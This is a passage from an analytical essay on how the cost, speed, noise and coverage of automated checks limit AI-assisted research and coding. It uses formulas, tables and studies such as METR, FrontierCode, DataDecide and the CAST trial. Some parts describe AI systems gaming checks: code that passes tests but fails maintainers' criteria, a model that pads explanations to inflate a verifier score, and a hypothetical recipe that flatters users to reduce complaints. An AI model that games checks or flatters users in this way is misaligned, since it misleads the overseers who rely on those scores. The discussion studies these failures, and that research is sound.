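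Tests are much closer to complete on small, self-contained problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 AI-written corrections that had passed a benchmark's tests and submitted them to the larger hidden test suites of LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. Only four failed. The hidden suites test only whether a program works, but very little else matters for an exercise that nobody will maintain.

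### Newer models on FrontierCode

FrontierCode has results for models released after METR's study. Its tasks come from open-source maintainers, who turn their standards into grading criteria. A solution that breaks any blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria affect the scores of solutions that break none. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 52% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13% on the hardest 50.

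One task was to add a function that would print all warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The code would pass an ordinary test of the program's output, but it failed the maintainer's criteria.

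Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October. The same models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The newest models still often miss requirements that maintainers care about, at least when a task leaves some of them unstated.

These scores don't show whether the gap between tests and review has narrowed since METR's study, because Cognition did not publish a test-only score for the same solutions. They are also weighted averages, not the share of patches fit to merge. Cognition sells a coding agent and has its own model in the ranking, so it has an interest in how people measure coding. Its June announcement says FrontierCode cuts errors by 81%, but is inconsistent about what that figure covers. In one place it is the reduction in wrongly accepted solutions compared with one other benchmark, and in another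 it is the reduction in all grading errors compared with several.

### The checking that people still have to do

Partial coverage also limits how much time automation can save. Let *u* be the share of the checking work, measured in hours, that the automatic check doesn't cover. If people still have to do that part at their old speed, then checking as a whole speeds up by at most

1 / *u*

Amdahl's argument applies here too. Suppose a full review of a sycophancy recipe takes ten hours, and a benchmark replaces six of them. Reviewers still spend four hours on each recipe, so *u* is 0.4 and the review can become at most 2.5 times as fast. If AI also triples the number of recipes that need a review, the reviewers' total workload rises by 20%.

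METR's repair times allow a similar calculation for whole programming tasks. If a person needs 26 minutes to finish a job that used to take 78, the job can go at most three times as fast, even if the agent's part takes no time. At 42 minutes, the average for all the reviewed submissions, the limit is just under twice as fast. The time spent reading the code before repairing it could lower both limits.

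People can save more time by reviewing only the attempts that pass the automatic check. If one recipe in 20 passes, reviewers spend a twentieth as many hours per recipe submitted. But each passing recipe still needs its four hours of review, and skipping that review would be risky because any recipe that exploits a gap in the check will be among those that passed.

Better tests can reduce *u*. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 484 patches that had passed their task's tests but that the researchers classed as wrong. New tests caught 264 of them. The researchers kept a new test only if the reference solution and every other patch they considered correct passed it. They left 81 tasks unchanged, most often because the reference was the only correct patch available, so they couldn't tell whether a new test was too strict.

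AI reviewers might take over much of the checking that tests leave out. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already replace human inspection. It describes the rise in SWE-bench scores, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, as its most direct evidence, and also cites agents' abilities as reviewers and studies of productivity. But SWE-bench scores come from the kind of tests that METR compared with maintainers' verdicts, so they can't show that agents notice what the tests miss.

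Direct trials of AI reviewers are more informative. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models patches that looked plausible but were wrong. The smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. More thorough reading would not have been enough in those 16 cases, because the model had already found the problem. Of the 27 false alarms across the models, nine were on patches that shared a defect with the official fix, so the AI reviewer may have been right in those cases and the answer key incomplete.

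## Redesigning a check by trading one dimension for another

An AI reviewer can add coverage to a set of tests, but each review costs money, and two reviews of the same patch may disagree. Most other ways of improving a check also make it worse on another dimension.

| Change to the check | What improves | What may get worse | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | Noise | Cost | Repeats agree with one another but not with a fuller review |
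| Shrink the experiment | Cost and latency | Coverage | The ranking of recipes changes at full size |
| Stop weak runs early | Cost | Latency, and coverage of late progress | Some stopped runs, continued to the end, beat the winner |
| Put cheap tests first | Cost | Coverage | Attempts that failed the cheap test do well on the expensive one |
| Add different tests | Coverage | Cost | The new tests nearly always agree with the old ones |
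| Use an early indicator | Latency | Coverage | The indicator improves but the outcome doesn't |

Several of these signs appear only if the team spends money on attempts it would otherwise have dropped.

### Dividing 64 checks among attempts

Suppose the sycophancy team can afford 64 units of checking, where one unit is a single test on a small set of questions. As in the example of the winner's curse, the recipes' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a single-unit check has noise of 6 points. If the team checks each recipe *m* times, it can try 64/*m* recipes, and the noise variance falls to 36/*m*. The winner's expected true advantage over the average recipe is then

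*κ* × 4 / √(4 + 36/*m*)

where *κ* is the expected best of 64/*m* draws.

| Attempts | Checks of each | Apparent gain, in points | Expected true gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 2 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The team does best with 8 to 16 attempts. Checking 64 attempts once each would produce the highest score, but on average it would yield a slightly worse recipe than checking 4 attempts 16 times each.

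The table leaves out the cost of preparing the recipes. In the running example, the agent's preparation costs $4 per recipe and a check costs $2, so preparing a recipe uses two units. If the 64 units must cover both preparation and checks, the best plan is 8 recipes with six checks each, for a gain of 1.8 points. A researcher's preparation costs as much as 600 checks, so a team without the agent should repeat each check dozens of times before paying for another recipe. AI assistance shifts the best plan towards more attempts and fewer repeats, but checking each recipe only once is still a poor plan with this much noise.

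### New programs or new seeds

If the team wants to know whether an idea is good, it can repeat the check by running the same program with another seed or by having an agent write a new program for the idea. Ning and colleagues give a rule for dividing the effort. Suppose the team writes *J* programs and runs each with *K* seeds. Let *σ*ₘ be the standard deviation between programs and *σ*ᵣ the standard deviation between seeds. The variance of the idea's average score is

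*σ*ₘ² / *J* + *σ*ᵣ² / (*JK*)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. Extra programs shrink both, but each one costs more. If writing a program costs *c*ₘ and running a seed costs *c*ᵣ, the most precise estimate for a given budget uses

*K* = (*σ*ᵣ / *σ*ₘ) × √(*c*ₘ / *c*ᵣ)

seeds per program. Since *K* has to be a whole number, the practical question is usually whether to run a second seed at all. It pays only if *c*ₘ/*c*ᵣ is greater than 2*σ*ₘ²/*σ*ᵣ².

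With the times and variances that Ning and colleagues measured, the formula gives a *K* of about 0.6 for their limited agent and 0.9 for the freer one, which is why they favoured new programs over extra seeds. For the sycophancy team, suppose results vary as much between programs as between seeds. If a researcher writes each program for $1,200 and a seed costs $2, the best choice is about 24 seeds per program. If an agent writes it for $4, one seed and two seeds do equally well. When programs are this cheap, it makes sense to test an idea with several separate ones, which few human teams could have justified.

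### Stopping weak runs early

So far every attempt has received the same number of checks, even attempts that looked bad from the start. Successive halving gives each attempt a small share of the budget, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to choosing the settings of a training run, such as the step size for each update.

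The method divides the budget equally between stages. With 16 attempts there are four stages, so 64 units allow 16 units for each:

| Stage | Attempts remaining | New checks of each | Total checks of each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

After the last stage, the team keeps whichever of the two has the better average. With the same noise as before, the expected true gain is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for giving all 16 attempts four checks. The extra gain comes from concentrating the checks on recipes that still have a chance of winning. However, the team has to wait for four sets of verdicts instead of one. If a check takes two weeks, the wait is eight weeks instead of two.

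Ning and colleagues tried a simpler version of this on their saved results. They started with one program for each of four ideas, then added four more for each of the two leaders, for a total of 12 programs instead of the 20 needed to give every idea five. With the freer agent, the chosen idea fell short of the best by an average of 0.32 accuracy points, compared with 0.27 when they used all 20 programs and 0.41 when they used only the first four. With the limited agent, four programs did as well as 20, though the uncertainty was large.

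Jamieson and Talwalkar were mainly interested in a different kind of extra check, training each model for longer. All the models train for a while, then the worse half stop and the rest continue, which saves a lot of computing. In their experiments, this method typically reached a similar accuracy about ten times faster than the methods they compared it with.

A half-trained model's score may be far from its final one, which makes early comparisons risky. Jamieson and Talwalkar show when they are safe. If two runs will finish at 70 and 74, their scores are certain to be in the right order once each is less than 2 points (half the gap) from its final value. But nobody knows in advance how quickly a run will get that close, so the team can never be sure that a run it stopped wasn't the best. The team is most likely to discard a recipe that learns slowly at first but finishes well.

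### Smaller experiments

A team can also save money by training a smaller model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models correctly identify the better training data. They compared 25 data recipes (collections of training text with different sources and filters) by training models on each at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three random seeds. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. A company would normally train only the most promising recipe at full size, but they trained all 25, so they could see what the small experiments would have missed.

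About 80% of the time, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two recipes would give the billion-parameter model a higher average score on ten benchmarks. The smaller run needed about 2% of the larger run's computing, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolating it. None predicted winners better than ranking recipes at one size with the same amount of computing. This is slightly surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that a recipe that is behind at that size will overtake the others at a larger one. Partly trained larger models were as informative as fully trained smaller ones that used the same amount of computing, which is encouraging for teams that stop runs early.

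Benchmarks varied widely around the average. Small models could predict the results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less computing than the full run. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, predictions were little better than chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

How the team scores the small model matters too, because a model that fails almost every programming problem gets nearly the same score whatever its training data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the accuracy of their predictions on two programming benchmarks rose from near chance to about 80%. This is one of the few improvements without an obvious trade-off, since it costs almost nothing extra. But the same change didn't help on two maths benchmarks,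 and for larger models the ordinary score was often the better predictor.

These results cover choices of training data, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, and the largest model was small by current standards. A sycophancy recipe might not transfer as well, especially if the behaviour appears only in more capable models.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A small experiment that is right 80% of the time is more useful for choosing what to test next than for making the final decision. If small and full scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the chance that they put two recipes in the same order is

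1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the angle in radians. An 80% success rate then corresponds to an *r* of about 0.81. Suppose the sycophancy team has a small experiment this good, which costs 2.25% as much as its $50,000 training run, or $1,125. The agent prepares each recipe for $4, and the full run is exact. The team could spend $1 million in these ways:

| Plan | Expected true gain, in standard deviations |
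|---|---|
| 19 full runs | 1.8 |
| 885 small experiments | 2.6 |
| 442 small experiments, then full runs of the best 10 | 2.9 |

The combined plan does best because the small experiments reject hundreds of weak recipes with little compute, and the full runs correct some of the small experiments' mistakes among the top-ranked recipes. The full runs would also expose a recipe that did well only by exploiting the small experiment, a possibility the normal distribution doesn't account for.

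Google's AlphaEvolve uses a similar arrangement, called an evaluation cascade. Each candidate program takes increasingly difficult tests, moving on to the next only if it has done well enough so far. This saves the most time when many candidates are obviously broken, since a one-second test can screen them out before an hour-long one.

The order and strictness of the tests both matter. If a cheap test wrongly rejects a fifth of good recipes, later tests can't recover them. To estimate this loss, the sycophancy team would do better to test the first stage against a medium-sized experiment than to send a few randomly chosen rejects to the full run. Each full run costs $50,000, so the team could hardly afford enough of them for a precise estimate.

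### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known test of small experiments run by an AI agent is autoresearch, the system behind Karpathy's 700 experiments. According to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, the agent could change one file, had one score to improve, and had a fixed time limit for each experiment. The limit was five minutes, and the program that built and trained the model was only 630 lines long.

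According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a second-hand account of the project, the agent found its 20 successful changes, roughly 3% of those it tried, on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then tested them on a 24-layer model, which reached the performance of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, which is the 11% gain.

This is good evidence that the small experiments found real improvements, since luck on a five-minute run wouldn't make a different model train faster. But the test combined all 20 changes, so some may have done nothing for the larger model or even slowed it down. Karpathy also reported that a gain from one overnight session did not reproduce in the next.

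Gao and colleagues ran a search on the same training task, starting from Karpathy's original program. One accepted change improved the score by only 0.0005, less than the typical noise of 0.0007, so the improvement could easily disappear when someone repeats the run.

The largest gain in that search was 0.009, about 13 times the noise, so it was almost certainly real. It came from halving the amount of text the model processes before each update, which let it make about twice as many updates in five minutes. But a model that trains for days makes plenty of updates anyway and might not benefit. Repeating the five-minute run would reveal whether a gain was just noise, but only a longer run could reveal whether it carries over to longer training.

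Karpathy wrote that agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute such as training a smaller network. DataDecide suggests that such substitutes work much better for some measures than for others. Karpathy's plan for large laboratories is more cautious, because agents tune small models first and then promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones.

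Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger search of this kind. Its agents did about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips, to reduce the number of training steps a model needs to reach a target. The human record was 2,990 steps, and the best agent reduced it to 2,930, or 2% fewer. People had already worked hard on that record, so a small gain isn't surprising. Counting steps instead of minutes removes noise from differences in chip speed, but it doesn't show whether a change makes each step slower.

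### Adding different tests

A team can recover some coverage by adding tests that measure different things. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a version of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web-page templates. Willison (2026) reports that each experiment ran Liquid's existing test suite as well as a speed benchmark. With the benchmark alone, a program could have scored well by skipping part of the work. After about 120 experiments, the combined time for reading and filling in templates had fallen by 53%.

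Whether a new test helps depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the existing ones. If *k* tests each have a correlation of *r* with true quality and a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average has a correlation with quality of

*r* × √( *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) )

Suppose four sycophancy benchmarks each have a correlation *r* of 0.6 with true quality. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation *ρ* between any two of them is 0.36, and their average has a correlation of 0.83 with quality. If they all use short factual questions and *ρ* is 0.8, the average reaches only 0.65, though the set costs just as much to run. Before paying for another benchmark, a team can check whether it ranks existing recipes differently from the old ones, but the team also needs some evidence that the differences reflect quality. The automated alignment studies give some evidence on how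 many benchmarks it takes before gains become general.

Some requirements also shouldn't be averaged with others. For example, a higher score for honesty about poetry shouldn't offset dangerous medical advice. For a requirement like medical safety, the team needs a test that every recipe must pass, whatever its other scores.

### Early indicators and the CAST trial

When an outcome takes months or years to appear, a team may instead use something it can measure sooner, which medical researchers call a surrogate outcome. The classic warning about surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987.

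Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. The trial first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. It then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to receive either the drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded by the early indicator before the comparison began.

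The final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The extra beats really did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could cause dangerous rhythms themselves. In a simple linear model, let *a* be a treatment's effect on the indicator, *b* the effect of the indicator on the outcome, and *d* the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. The total effect is

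*ab* + *d*

Records of untreated patients can at best reveal *b*, but they contain no information about *d*, which was large and harmful for these drugs. An indicator can therefore predict an outcome well among patients, or among existing models, and still mislead about a new treatment.

The sycophancy team could make this mistake while waiting for its quarterly survey. Suppose it notices that models with fewer complaints in their first week usually do better in the survey, and starts choosing the recipes with the fewest first-week complaints. A recipe that makes the model flatter people would probably reduce complaints at once, since users like to hear that they are right, so the indicator would improve because sycophancy had got worse.

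To guard against this, the team should survey users of several different kinds of recipe and check whether changes in complaints predicted changes in honesty. It should also keep surveying users of the winning recipes. A doctor testing one drug has only one *d* to worry about, but an agent that tries hundreds of changes is much more likely to find one that reduces complaints by some means other than improving honesty.

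### Having an agent build the check

All of these changes require someone to design the new check. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could do that work. Their check, the Universal Verifier, uses language models to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web, such as buying a particular product. It writes a list of criteria before seeing what the agent did, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. A separate step looks for side effects, such as an added warranty that the user didn't request. To reduce noise, the last few steps can run several times and take a majority vote.

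A human expert developed this check over three weeks and 32 experiments. The researchers then deleted its instructions, about 2,000 lines, and asked a coding agent to write new ones. The agent kept the surrounding program and the expert's general design principles, and could compare its verdicts with human labels for 140 web tasks. The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

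The agent's check reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day, while the expert's reached about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, although the two kappas give a ratio closer to 80%. The agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes behind the expert's biggest improvements. It did better when it started from the expert's finished version, which it improved further.

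Noise affected this work too. The agent accepted a version with a good score, then rejected two changes because they scored worse. When it reran the accepted version unchanged, it found that the earlier score had been lucky. It then retried one of the rejected changes and kept it.

The saving in time is real, but it doesn't account for the human labels the agent needed to tell whether an edit had helped. The agent also used the same 140 tasks to choose its edits and measure the result. Another agent looked for test examples copied into the instructions, but that wouldn't remove the effect of choosing edits that happened to suit those tasks. A test on held-out tasks would probably give a somewhat lower kappa.

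It's also hard to say how good the expert's own check is. Rosset and colleagues report that it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. On a second set of 106 tasks, this depends on labels that people gave after seeing the check's verdict. With the labels they gave beforehand, the check's kappa for whether the task succeeded was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people. Nearly all the people who changed their minds did so because the check pointed to a failure they had missed. They may have been correcting real mistakes, or they may have trusted the check too much.

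On the original 140 tasks, the expert's check passed only about 1% of failed attempts but rejected about a third of successful ones. That trade is sensible if an agent will search against the check, because the search would concentrate on any failures the check wrongly passed. It would be a bad trade for a team with 19 expensive attempts, which would have too few successes to discard a third of them.

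## Predicting how much AI assistance will help a given task

Once a team has rated its check on cost, latency, noise and coverage, it can estimate what an AI agent would add to a project. Suppose the sycophancy team has $60,000 and twelve weeks. The first row of the table assumes a good check, which costs $2, returns an exact result in half an hour and covers everything the team cares about. Each later row makes one dimension worse and leaves the rest unchanged. As before, a recipe takes the researcher 8 hours and $1,200 to prepare, and the agent 1 hour and $4. Each cell gives the researcher's figure, then the agent's.

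| Check | Attempts the money buys | Most rounds possible | True gain from the best attempt, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49 / 10,000 | 49 / 1,344 | 2.2 / 3.9 |
| Costly: $1,200 | 25 / 49 | 25 / 49 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Slow: two weeks | 49 / 10,000 | 5 / 5 | 2.2 / 3.9 |
| Noisy: random error of 6 points | 49 / 10,000 | 49 / 1,344 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| Partial: correlation of 0.6 with true value | 49 / 10,000 | 49 / 1,344 | 1.3 / 2.3 |

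The last column assumes that the team tests all its recipes in one batch and keeps the one with the highest score, and that no recipe exploits a gap in the check. In the noisy row, true scores again have a standard deviation of 2 points, so only a tenth of the winner's measured lead is real.

With the costly check, the agent can try only as many recipes as the researcher could with the good check. With the slow check, the agent gets no more rounds than the researcher, but it can still test 2,000 recipes in each round, compared with the researcher's 10. This helps if the team has plenty of ideas that don't depend on one another.

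Noise and poor coverage reduce the researcher's gain and the agent's in the same proportion, so the agent gains about 1.7 times as much as the researcher with the good, noisy and partial checks alike. AI still helps less when the verdicts are bad, which this ratio alone doesn't show. The agent's extra attempts add 1.6 standard deviations of true quality with the good check, 1.0 with the partial one and only 0.5 with the noisy one.

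### How one fault makes another worse

Repeating a noisy check makes each verdict more expensive. Suppose the team checks every recipe 16 times, which cuts the noise from 6 points to 1.5. At $2 a check, a verdict now costs $32, and the agent makes 34 times as many attempts per dollar as the researcher, down from 200 times. The repeats are still worth the money, because they raise the agent's expected gain from 1.2 to 2.7 standard deviations and the researcher's from 0.7 to 1.8. The ratio of the agent's gain to the researcher's falls from 1.7 to 1.5. But if a single check costs $1,200, 16 of them cost $19,200, and the agent makes only 6% more attempts than the researcher for the same money.

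*Feedback Over Form* (2026), which used an evolutionary search to design groups of small language models that write code together, gives an example of this cost. Scores from single runs fell by 5 to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs, and they recommend three to five runs per candidate in future searches. Repeats can also add to latency. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), the check includes random simulations of transmission errors, and a more accurate estimate takes longer to run.

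The extra cost is smaller if the team chooses its repeats well. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied AI searches for better scaffolds, the programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. After testing the first ten candidates on all 300 questions, they could test later ones on only 60. They correctly ordered 73% of closely matched pairs when these later candidates all got the same informative questions, compared with 63% when each got its own random 60.

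They then ran the more thorough tests only on the strongest candidates at the end. This used about half as many evaluations as testing everything in full, and the average result was better in most settings. Each setting had only three runs, so the reduction in evaluations is more convincing than the improvement in results.

A team can also pay to fix poor coverage. If people spend four hours per recipe reviewing what the partial check misses, each attempt costs $600 more. The budget then buys 99 attempts by the agent or 33 by the researcher, so the agent gets 3 times as many attempts instead of 200 times as many. The expected gain becomes 2.5 standard deviations for the agent and 2.1 for the researcher. The review helps the researcher much more because the agent was already making up for some of the check's weakness with more attempts. Reviewing only the top-scoring recipes would cost less.

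When a check is noisy and partial, repeating it reduces only the noise. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) used a benchmark that scores programs that schedule database transactions. Each evaluation draws one random workload, so the researchers retested the best program from each search. But the benchmark doesn't confirm that a schedule includes the whole workload, so a program that leaves some of it out can pass every time.

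Large experiments tend to have both high cost and high latency. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that ran experiments on post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learnt from large amounts of text. A typical training job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. The agents spent 3.6% of the session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs. The chips cost about $10,800, and the agents' model calls cost $1,074.

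If the agents had reasoned instantly, their sessions would have been less than 4% shorter. If their model calls had been free, the same money would have bought about 10% more experiments. A faster or cheaper agent would therefore add very little to this project. These figures don't measure the agents' advantage over human researchers, who would have needed far longer than a few seconds to read each result and decide what to do next.

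### When a single score is enough

It would be simpler to give each task one score for how easy it is to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) make the best case for this in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from American occupations for how well they suit reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a physical body scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as how objectively someone can verify the result, how easily software can simulate the setting and how often feedback arrives. The score for each of these tasks is the unweighted average of its eight ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100.

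A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the ratings. Tasks with objective results also tend to have quick feedback and settings that are easy to simulate, so one score separates data entry from the work of a chief executive quite well. Two other language models ranked occupations in nearly the same order. However, the model rated all eight properties in one response, after reasoning about the task as a whole, so its overall judgment may have made the ratings more alike than they should be.

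Averaging is misleading when one bad rating can rule a task out. A task with seven 10s and one 1 scores 87.5, while the top occupation, data entry, averages 76. If the 1 is for simulation, training would be "impractical" by the paper's description. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink avoid this problem for physical work because they reason that good ratings elsewhere can't make up for the need for a body. The same reasoning applies to a check that takes ten years.

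A team also can't tell from an average what to fix. The four faulty checks in the table could all have the same score, but each needs a different remedy: a cheaper experiment, larger batches, more repeats or a different test.

A single score is enough to sort broad groups of tasks whose ratings rise and fall together, or to compare tasks with the same main weakness. For planning one project, it makes more sense to report the worst rating and name its dimension. The instructions for the job ratings have the model predict this "binding constraint" before it scores anything, and a research team would probably find that prediction more useful than the average.

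### Greenblatt's estimates for software

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research on software tasks gives one of the few numerical estimates of how much an easy check matters. It concerns tasks for which an agent can develop and run a good test suite or benchmark without much difficulty. Greenblatt also separates out the tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

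For this narrower group, he estimates that AI's time horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and thinks well over 100 is plausible. He put the horizon at between a month and several years of human work as of 1 March 2026, assuming the AI's budget for model calls and experiments was about what a human would cost. The horizon for 90% reliability would be much shorter. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, the horizon for the easily checked group is 40 to 60 times as long as for ordinary company work.

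Greenblatt also ranks tasks by who can run the check. AI does best on tasks where the agent can check its own work. It does much worse on tasks where developers can readily check the result for training or evaluation but the agent can't. Performance drops much less from there to tasks that are harder for anyone to check. This fits the argument about rounds, because a cheap, fast check doesn't help an agent choose its next step if the agent can't run it.

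He tried his own agent system on a problem in AI research and on the two software projects mentioned earlier, which would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He judged that the agents had done 3 to 12 months of useful work on the software projects. One program matched or came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The AI research problem was to improve something that people had already optimised well, and the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it.

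Greenblatt counts all three tasks as easy and cheap to verify, so a single score would have predicted similar results, but the agents did roughly ten to a hundred times as much work, measured in human time, on the software projects as on the research task. Ratings on separate dimensions predict this difference a little better. The agents in the research task wasted resources and spent a long time waiting for runs, which suggests that its check was slower and more expensive than a software test.

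But the main obstacles were finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing time between them, and none of the four ratings measures those. The starting point also mattered, because many changes will improve a program that is missing a lot of features, while the average change to one that experts have already tuned probably makes it worse. The agent then needs many more attempts to find a good change. The ratings are therefore better at setting an upper limit on AI's help than at predicting how close a project will come to that limit.

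This is limited evidence, because Greenblatt judged his own system on undisclosed tasks, and no person did the same tasks for comparison. But he ran the system several times with different prompts and settings and found that the results changed surprisingly little.

### Other explanations for the gap

Greenblatt's estimates also don't isolate the effect of the check, because easily checked tasks differ from other tasks in several ways. For example, an agent may do well on them because its model practised similar work in training, even if running the check during the project adds little. Wei's law is about this training effect, while Greenblatt thinks checks help both in training and in use.

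Greenblatt's ranking gives some reason to think that using the check matters more than training on it. He sees the largest drop on tasks that only developers can check. Developers can train models on those tasks too, so AI should do almost as well on them if training explained most of the advantage. But the ranking is his impression, and he did not compare the same tasks with and without access to the check.

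Easily checked tasks also tend to need fewer new ideas. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the human effort that a task still needs when AI does the rest. Let *ν* be the share of decisions for which the AI can't predict what the person wants, and let *v* run from 0 for a task with no automatic check to 1 for a task with a complete one. In Liang's illustration, the human effort per decision is

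*ν*(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02

The first term is the human work on new decisions, which falls when the AI can use a check to correct itself. The second is human checking, and the third is a fixed cost of coordination. For a fairly routine task (*ν* of 0.1) and a very novel one (*ν* of 0.8), the formula gives:

| | Complete automatic check | No automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 0.04 | 0.17 |
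| Novel task | 0.18 | 0.87 |

Comparing only routine, checkable tasks with novel, uncheckable ones would show a 22-fold difference in human effort, but not how much of it came from the check. This is because removing the check from a routine, checkable task has almost the same effect as making the task novel. The numbers in the formula are assumptions, so the table only illustrates the problem.

There is a little evidence that a lack of new ideas isn't always the problem. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* started with hypotheses that resembled the initial approaches of the researchers who wrote the original papers. The agents then chose badly among their hypotheses, and a better check might have helped them choose.

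Some tasks are also easier to divide up. A commenter on Redwood Research's post argues that a large team could finish many of Greenblatt's software tasks even if each person worked on them only briefly and knew little about the whole. To rebuild an existing program, for example, each person can take one failing test, see how the original behaves and fix that part. The commenter suggests measuring how long each team member would need to stay on the project. By that measure, AI's horizon for these tasks might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year.

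Greenblatt broadly agrees and thinks a horizon of a few days is reasonably likely on the new measure. He adds that a one-week horizon would then mean much more, because AI could apply a lot of labour to any project that can easily be split into parts. The disagreement matters for research tasks because a cheap check may help much less on a problem where one person has to understand the whole.

A task can also become easier to check as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes attempts by 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment on AI debate. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded only on whether the whole experiment was correct, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post argues that the task would have looked uncheckable in 2023 because the attempts were too poor for a check to tell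 them apart.

This is a useful warning against treating checkability as a fixed property of a task. However, the post's list of requirements separated some of the early models, so a more detailed check would have shown progress here that a pass-or-fail verdict missed. The evidence also comes from one task, with three attempts per model.

### Experiments that change the check itself

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a check is to vary it while keeping the task the same. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained small language models to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of each request determined the decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They then made the check worse in one way at a time. The model's average true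 score was 0.73 before this training, and the table shows where it ended in the main runs.

| Check used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.64 |
| No penalty for padding the explanation | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Rewards the right decision and ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
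| One of the program's rules missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |

The check with 15% noise and the check that ignored padding did about the same damage, but they would look very different to a developer. The noisy check underrated the model. With the check that ignored padding, the model learnt to cite about eight features where three might be enough, and it was scored 0.94 when its true score was 0.67. The check with a missing rule did no clear harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

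Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from how often a check prefers the worse of two explanations. Combined with the share of training steps that taught the model anything, this error rate fitted the main runs well. But checks that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as checks that underrated them at the same error rate, so predicting the damage also requires knowing which way a check errs. In ten further runs with different software and models, ignoring padding lowered the true score every time, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22, so the direction of this effect is much better established than its size.

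*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar work, also concludes that how often a check errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly delay learning, while exploitable ones can stop the model improving or make it collapse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested purely random errors in training on mathematics. The average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when the check wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, and to 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones.

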